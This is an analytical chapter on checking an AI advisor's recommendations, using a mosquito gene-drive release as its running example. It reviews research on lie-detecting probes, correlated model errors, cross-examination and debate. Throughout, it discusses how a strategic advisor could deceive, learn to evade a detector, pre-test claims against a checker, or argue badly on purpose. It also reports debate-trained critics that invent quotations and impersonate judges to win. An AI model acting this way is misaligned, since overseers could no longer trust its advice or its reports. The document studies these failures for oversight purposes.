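A lie detector has to be tested on known lies, a positive control like the one Kaur recommends for safety tests. Researchers get these lies by telling a model to lie, by pressuring it to contradict facts it has stated before, or by planting a secret motive, as in the corrupted Haiku. A strategic advisor that wanted the mosquitoes released would be lying for its own reasons, on a subject where nobody knows the truth. The government could not reliably label a collection of such lies unless it had already caught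 the advisor.

The probe results show how much this could matter, because the same standard probe ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing depending on the kind of deception. An auditor who had tried it only on the persuasion game would have expected it to catch almost every lie. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about autoencoders. Researchers can confirm a finding by other means, as advised, when it concerns a language fault or a rhyme, but the only confirmed cases of hidden goals are ones that researchers planted.

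A detector can also stop working when the model changes. In Dingeto's experiments, the accuracy of probes fitted to a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, although the information was still present and a simple realignment restored the probes. Developers therefore need to retest a probe after every update to the advisor. They should also be careful about using a detector as a training signal. If they reward the advisor for answers that don't trigger the detector, a lack of alerts may only show that the advisor has learned to avoid triggering it.

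The search can still be useful. An auditor can test a probe on many kinds of deception and give most weight to the results for those that resemble the feared case. For the gene drive, that would be concealing a risk to get a project approved. Similarly, Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations first decide which kind of deception worries them and then choose a probe to match. This still assumes that the lies an advisor tells on its own resemble, inside the model, the lies that people have asked for.

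### An honest advisor can still be wrong

If the advisor has learned a false figure for how far mosquitoes fly, it can report that figure sincerely, and even a perfect lie detector won't flag it. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 800 are good, 180 are honest mistakes and 20 come from a strategic advisor. Removing all 20 lies would leave 800 good recommendations out of 980, raising confidence only from 80% to 82%.

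But those 20 were also why ordinary checks could never raise the odds above 40 to 1. If other checks had removed the honest mistakes, a detector that caught 62% of the strategic lies and wrongly flagged 5% of good advice would leave 760 good recommendations and about eight bad ones, or odds of about 100 to 1. The standard probe, which caught only 17% of the lies, would raise the odds from 40 to 1 to about 46 to 1. A detector that is far from perfect could therefore help with a decision like the mosquito release if it caught enough of a strategic advisor's lies, but nobody has been able to measure how many it would catch.

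Developers are likely to rely more on such tools as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey says this is one reason the team at Anthropic has changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, and now puts more of its effort into research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't express. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

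## Asking a second model whether the first is right

The government usually can't read a commercial advisor's activations, but anyone can ask another company's model the same question. Suppose a second model studies the ecological data and also recommends releasing the mosquitoes. As Goldman argued about human experts, this agreement is evidence only if the second model is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

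### How often two models are wrong together

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared errors, which occur when both models in a pair accept the same false claim. The pairs were drawn from 15 open models, which came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, on subjects such as the sizes of numbers, the contents of a passage and popular misconceptions.

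To work out how often this happens, consider only the false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let E₂ be the same for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of shared error. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. The covariance also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)]. Therefore

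rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, this rate rises by ρ × 0.300 × 0.218, where the last two numbers are the standard deviations of the models' errors. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds about 2 percentage points and brings the rate to about 2.5%. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the second model accepts only 5% of false claims. It reaches 5% at a correlation of about 0.69, when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

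The table shows what the second model's agreement would be worth to a government that is 80% confident in the first model's recommendation. It assumes that the second model endorses 95% of the good recommendations it sees:

| Errors of the two models | Both accept a false claim | First model's errors that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence, starting from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
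| Independent | 0.5% | 5% | 19 | 0.99 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| Largest possible overlap | 5% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.88 |

The government needed odds of 20 to 1, or a little over 95%. A second opinion is enough to reach that if the models' errors are independent, but it falls just short if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, even though each model is just as accurate. The middle row is fairly realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' answers.

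Their models made many more errors than the models in the example did. Pairs accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, mostly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After the researchers adjusted the cutoffs to remove most of this tendency, the rate fell to 13.3%. The models had to answer in one word, without written reasoning, so a current advisor would probably do much better on the same claims, though the formula would still apply to it.

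### Shared errors that show up as contradictions

Calculating the rate requires claims already known to be true or false, and the government has few of those about gene drives. Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for a lower limit on the rate that anyone can calculate from the models' answers alone. Their method extends the search for contradictions that Fluri and colleagues had applied to single models.

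One study pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the other is that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made an error, which can be detected without comparing the numbers. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor in the study, is a lower limit on the rate of shared error.

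Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Those answers contain no contradiction, so they look like the answers of two models that are both right.

No further analysis of the same answers can find those four. If both models accept that sixty-one is larger and reject that it is smaller, they are answering just as they would if it really were larger. Finding the error requires someone who knows which claim is true. Without that knowledge, the only upper limit on how often both models accept a false claim is how often they both accept a claim, since in principle all of those claims could be false.

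The floor accounted for 71 to 98% of the shared errors in the models' original answers, depending on the dataset, because models that say yes to everything often contradict themselves. With the adjusted cutoffs, it accounted for 30 to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted with these cutoffs were false, but the floor could only establish that at least 2 to 11% were. Half of all the claims were false, so the models' agreement would be more reliable in a report that was mostly true. The method is least informative about models trained to answer opposites consistently, which a government would most want as advisors, because their floor would be close to zero however many errors they shared with other models.

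The staff could ask both models whether the gene drive will spread to another species and, in a separate conversation, whether it will stay in the target species. If both models answer yes to both questions, the staff have found a shared error. This test works only if the two claims can't both be true. "The release will reduce malaria in the cities" and "The release will increase malaria in the villages" could both be true, so accepting both would not reveal an error.

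### More different models or more accurate ones

Taking the second opinion from a different family of models did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with probes trained to recognise true claims. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the rate of shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

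That rise was probably an accident of the sample. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, the second type of probe gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The benefit of mixing families was therefore about one percentage point at best, while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A government would learn far more by measuring the errors of the two models it plans to use than by checking who made them.

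The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% plus 16% times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.36, that is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, and removing the correlation would reduce it to 4%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation would reduce it almost as much, to 4.2%.

Reading activations helped for the same reason. Both probes in a pair were wrong on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate. The second term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled claims, so the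 comparison doesn't show that activations are inherently a better guide than answers.

However, more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is a drawback when one is used to check the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a second set with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The link between accuracy and similar errors remained after the researchers allowed for shared developers. On the first set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared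 with only 2.2 for a shared developer.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but different models may share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. Some models may also be related in ways that outsiders can't see. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

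They also had the best model from each company mark other models' answers, using its own answers as the key. These judges overrated weaker models, because they marked shared errors as correct, and underrated stronger models, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves. The second problem matters if the government's advisor is better than any model available to check it.

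### How many opinions a panel is worth

Consulting ten models instead of two adds less than the number suggests. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. If each one's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With m independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the panel is worth:

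m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. It was about the same, at 0.78, without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For members of human crowds, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models were worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters:

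| Correlation between errors | Three forecasters | Nine | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | up to 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | up to 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | up to 1.3 |

The correlation of 0.77 is probably too high as a measure of how much the models' judgement overlapped. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will always be identical and have a correlation of 1, although neither has misjudged anything. Shared outcomes would also raise the correlation between individual human forecasters somewhat, so a fair comparison would need their errors on the same 568 questions.

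Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and the average of their forecasts was 11 points too high. Human forecasters may have some of the same biases. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community tended to err most on the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five subject areas. The community was still far more accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

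Larger panels have similar problems. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli that found nine leading models acting as judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

A vote among models can even be less accurate than one of the models alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

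The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but Manrique and colleagues point out that no way of counting the votes would have revealed which one.

Some of the questions that nearly every model got wrong depended on information that none of them had, such as an administrative resolution that wasn't in the prompt or a court ruling issued after their training. The same could happen with the mosquitoes if a laboratory never published a failed trial.

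### Whether models can judge advice at all

Most of these studies used questions with agreed answers. Judging a recommendation is harder, because someone has to weigh its importance and chance of success before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each model saw two proposals and had to choose the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of 92 pairs. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance. The study estimated that human experts would choose correctly 77% of the time.

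Even the 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If the 92 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort, and at low effort it chose correctly 48% of the time.

If the government is 80% confident that releasing the mosquitoes now is better than waiting, agreement from a judge that is right 60% of the time raises the government's confidence to 86%. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Agreement from a judge that is right 77% of the time would raise that confidence to 93%.

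Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When they removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. A ministry that shows the second model its own enthusiastic request for a malaria plan could easily cause the same error.

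The test measures agreement with experts, which may not be the same as good judgement. Anthropic explains in its summary that human judgement has to serve as the correct answer for tasks this hard to verify. The ten researchers who supplied the judgements agreed with each other only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The final set included only pairs of proposals to which a researcher had given clearly different scores, so the models were failing on what should have been the easier cases.

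A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* doubts that any participant had the resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter has a point, because the researchers had 90 minutes for the first reading of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. An ecologist and a model might both do better if they had a week to study the gene-drive data.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended research problems, and a separate AI agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, could match the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model in this test can drop a bad idea when its first experiment fails. Someone judging the mosquito release gets no such feedback before the decision, so the TASTE results are probably more relevant,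 even though both tests concern AI research.

### What disagreement shows

If one model accepts a claim and another rejects it, one of them is wrong, however similar their training was. We don't need to estimate how correlated their errors are to know this. Suppose the two models judge 200 yes-or-no claims in the mosquito report and disagree on 40. Together they have made at least 40 errors, so at least one of them is wrong about 20 or more claims. If they had agreed on all 200, they could have made anywhere from zero to 400 errors between them.

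Disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is wrong, and often the checker is. Suppose the advisor is wrong about 1% of claims and a weaker checker is wrong about 10%, independently. Among 1,000 claims, the checker will dispute 99 correct claims and nine wrong ones. The advisor is wrong in only one dispute in twelve, so a government that dropped every disputed claim would mostly discard good advice. Hill and Blair's plan to call in a human when the systems disagree makes more sense. The staff could give the disputed claims to an ecologist, or first have the models question each other.

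Many errors never lead to a dispute. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the second probe disagreed with the better probe on only about 40% of the better probe's errors. To choose which agreed claims to review, the researchers ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe in each pair. Among the 10% with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the agreed claims. This method needs no known answers beyond those used to train the probes, but it needs access to both models' activations.

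A strategic advisor can make disagreement rarer still. In the first example, the second model accepted 5% of false claims, and at a correlation of 0.3 it accepted about a quarter of an honest advisor's mistakes. An advisor that could consult the second model in advance could test false claims until it found some that the model accepted. The second model would then accept all of the bad advice and 95% of the good, so its agreement would be no reason to trust the advice. The government can make this harder by not revealing which models it will consult, though that helps less if most available models accept the same false claims.

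## Cross-examination and debate between models

The advisor chooses which figures to include in the mosquito report and which to leave vague, and a second model that only agrees or disagrees has to judge the report as written. Letting the second model ask questions reduces the advisor's control over what gets examined. If the report gives a 14% risk that the gene drive will spread to another species, the second model can ask how far the mosquitoes fly, which related species live within that range, and what the risk would be if the mosquitoes flew twice as far. The advisor then has to defend its figure against questions it didn't choose, and each new answer could contradict the report or an earlier answer.

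### One model questions another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed this idea from the courtroom. One model, the examinee, made a factual claim, and another, the examiner, tried to find out whether it was true. The same model could play both parts under different instructions. The examiner first wrote a set of questions about the claim, which the examinee answered one at a time. The examiner could then ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns, before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. It had no reference texts, so it relied on the examinee's answers and its own knowledge.

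In one examination, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera or any other gods are associated with marriage. The examinee replied that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejected the claim. The verdict is slightly harsh, since Hera is also a deity of marriage, but the examinee had contradicted itself as soon as the examiner asked the original question again in neutral words.

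Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions, taking 1,000 from each. The table shows the results when GPT-3 examined its own claims three times and the majority verdict counted. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures:

| Questions | GPT-3's claims that were right | False claims rejected | Right claims rejected | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
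| LAMA (simple facts) | 80% | 78% | 5% | 4.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74% | 72% | 5% | 3.4 |
| Natural Questions (real users' queries) | 50% | 77% | 20% | 3.4 |
| PopQA (facts about people, works and places) | 44% | 71% | 20% | 2.8 |

If a claim is 3.4 times as likely to pass cross-examination when it is true as when it is false, a pass would raise confidence in it from 80% to 93%. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure exposed only 18 to 23% of its false claims. The models tested are long out of date, and the errors a current AI advisor still makes may be harder to expose.

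Most of the failures occurred because the examinee also gave false answers to the examiner's questions. The researchers found this in about 80% of the cases they reviewed in which the examiner had accepted a false claim. For example, one examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. Both statements are true of a cube but false of an octahedron. An advisor with a mistaken but coherent picture of mosquito ecology could pass questioning in the same way.

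The method also worked on deliberate falsehoods. When the researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT invent wrong answers, majority verdicts rejected 76 to 99% of them. But during questioning, the researchers told the examinee only to answer questions about its claim, not to protect it. A strategic advisor would try to protect its claim by preparing consistent lies.

The government's staff could ask the questions themselves, but people don't always do this well. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment in which people used a model to answer exam questions. People who got the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, and those who got the wrong answer took 5.6. This suggests that many people succeeded by answering what they knew and trusting the model with the rest. It doesn't show that questioning does harm, because hard questions probably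 lead to longer conversations. In a new experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it were right 69% of the time. In another, 106 freelancers became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### The case for debate

Researchers call it consultancy when a single model argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of an AI has this structure, and cites a finding that many mistakes judges make in consultancies arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. In a debate, a second model argues for the opposite answer and has a reason to bring that evidence up.

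Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, hoping that people who couldn't judge an answer directly could still judge a debate about it. The debaters would divide the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reached one the judge could evaluate. A minister who can't estimate the risk that a gene drive will spread may well understand the objection that a study of caged mosquitoes can't show how far wild ones fly. A liar has to defend every part of a false case, while the opponent needs to expose only one. If this makes lies harder to defend than to expose, debaters will have the best chance of winning when they are honest.

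This argument assumes that the judge will recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, and that the opponent can find it. A dishonest debater may hide a mistake in an argument too long for anyone to search. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a version of debate designed to prevent this, in which an honest debater can provably win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that tiny changes in the underlying estimates don't affect the conclusion.

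Both debaters must also try to win. If the government had two copies of a strategic advisor debate the release, and both favored it, the copy assigned to oppose it could deliberately argue badly.

### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views of the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one, and then decided again. The copies had sources to cite, and judges could question them. In the consultancies, the model argued for the true answer about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

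Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of mistaken judges to change their answer, but those arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of correct judges to abandon theirs. Across all consultancies, judges finally agreed with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, so a judge's agreement had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. After a debate, the ratio was about 2.3, if judges were equally accurate on true and false claims. If the government started out 80% confident in a claim, a judge's agreement would raise its confidence to 84% after a consultancy and 90% after a debate.

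Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Their final probabilities had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After debates, the score was 0.231.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied debates on less familiar subjects with 507 people and several AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will tend to misjudge statements about how the United States regulated them. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns of up to 100 words.

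| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, scientific developments (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same developments | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, same developments | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |
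| Gemma-3-4B, same developments | 72.3% → 47.5% | not tested |

The improvement among people in the second study is unlikely to be due to chance, but they were still not reliable judges. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which would give a 95% interval around 57.6% of about 47 to 67%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing. The difference from the consultancy group's final accuracy could also easily be due to chance.

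Taking such judges' confidence into account can make their verdicts more accurate. When Carro and colleagues counted only judgements people made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. A government that held a debate about the release should therefore probably show it to several people, collect their verdicts separately and ask how sure they are.

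### Why the results differ

The judges' prior beliefs explain part of the difference. Most of the AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. With true beliefs, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%, and with false ones it fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same false beliefs, improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions may have confused the judges, because each judge had to answer from an assigned viewpoint but abandon it if the arguments were strong enough.

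AI judges sometimes do better than people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, models instructed to imitate individual people with particular views of COVID-19 judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments in which the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used questions about short stories, which the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. In a debate, an opponent will quote the awkward passages that a lone consultant can leave out. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an earlier AI judge that accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to. With a better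 judge, debate was still the only format in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debate then gave little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The mosquito decision has elements of both situations. If the advisor has left ten failed trials out of its report, an opposing model that quotes them gives the minister new information. If the two models disagree about how to calculate the risk of spread, the minister may have all the figures and still be unable to follow the argument.

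The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters, but a wider gap isn't always better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied whether debate could improve the verdicts that developers use as rewards in training. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was free to agree or disagree, commented on it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

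| Debaters and judge | Change in score when a critic joins | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judged by GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
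| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the government could test a pairing for both conditions beforehand, using problems with known answers.

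Where debate helped, it reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's first comment provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A second consultant didn't help either, at least on the programming problems. This suggests that a ministry could cheaply have one independent model criticise the report once and a person check the criticism.

A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same line of research, objects that this isn't really adversarial debate, since nothing forces the critic to oppose the proposer. The researchers agree. Their results apply best to an honest critic trying to help, and less well to a contest in which one side tries to deceive the judge.

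### When persuasion beats truth

Levy expected skilled debaters to outshine real experts, and training models to win debates could give them that skill. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The proposers' solutions became more accurate, but the critics learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer format, critics learned to call a solution correct in their first comment and then denounce it in their last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

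Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got better results with a Gemini model and harder problems. They compared a model trained alone to convince a weaker judge with one trained to convince it despite a critic. The lone model learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. It won more approval as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the lone model. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone model's peak and that result.

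This depended on limiting critics to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer comments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained on debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Telling the critic to be honest and impartial and to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it was rewarded for objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

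These results are a good reason to limit the length of arguments in a debate about the mosquitoes and to have software check every quotation. They give less reason to trust the debate itself. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on subjects without such answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the same worry, that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

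### Looking for the point in dispute

Two models that disagree about the release could also try to identify why their estimates differ. Suppose one puts the risk of spread at 10% and the other at 30%, and almost all of the difference comes from their assumptions about whether the target species interbreeds with a related one in the river delta. Ecologists could collect mosquitoes there and test them for signs of interbreeding. The minister could have those results this year rather than wait decades to check the forecasts.

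*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure. In each round, two models read each other's arguments and identify the crux, meaning the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

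The researchers tested this on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges got 62.1% right after these discussions and 49.2% after ordinary debates, in which neither model could change its mind. Choosing between the two answers at random would have given 50%. The judges would have done slightly better, at 64.6%, by always believing the model with the better record on these questions.

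The experiment also provides little evidence that finding a crux helps the judge. In the runs judged by GPT-4o-mini, the two models settled 607 of 619 disputes between themselves, leaving the judge only 12 to decide. The judge accepted the models' agreed answer in all but two cases. Since accuracy was only 62%, the models must have agreed on the wrong answer in roughly a third of the disputes. Jiang and colleagues call these agreement traps.

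An agreement trap leaves the government worse informed than before, because it hides the disagreement that had signalled an error. The staff should therefore record both models' original answers and ask for the crux before either model can revise its answer. The procedure also assumes that both models are cooperating honestly. A strategic advisor could steer the discussion towards a harmless crux or persuade an honest model to abandon the right answer.

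### Mistakes that neither debater will raise

Two debaters who share a false belief won't argue about it. If both think that the mosquitoes fly at most two kilometres, they may disagree about everything else in the report and leave that figure unchallenged. Assigning one of them to oppose the release doesn't solve this, because that debater can use only the evidence it has or can find. The experiments with human judges partly hide the problem because, although the debaters were copies of the same model, the researchers knew the right answer and made sure that one copy argued for it.

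In the earlier example of two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second repeats about a quarter of the first's mistakes. Suppose it exposes all the others, and the judge recognises 70% of those. Then 25% of bad advice passes because nobody challenges it, and another 22.5% passes because the judge isn't convinced. If 95% of good advice passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.475, or 2, which raises confidence in advice that passes from 80% to 89%. Even a perfect judge would raise it only to 94%, which is less than the government needs.

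A critic that is free to agree has a further advantage over one that must object, because its choice is some evidence of whether the advice is good. An assigned opponent will attack good advice as well as bad, so the fact that it objects is no evidence against the advice, and the judge has to assess the objections themselves. The government could first ask one model whether it agrees with the report, then have another make the strongest case against it, preferably after searching for its own sources.

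### Debating a forecast or a strategy

A quotation can settle a debate about a short story, but no document states how many people will have malaria in 2045. Two models that put the risk of spread at 14% and 30% may cite the same studies accurately and disagree only about how well results from cage experiments apply to wild populations. The judge then has less to check and is likely to rely more on prior beliefs and on how convincing each model sounds.

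Choosing a strategy also involves more than two options. A debate over whether to release the mosquitoes now or never could leave out waiting 18 months for the island trial, which may be better than both. Before assigning sides, the staff would need to list the options, ideally with help from someone who hasn't read the advisor's report.

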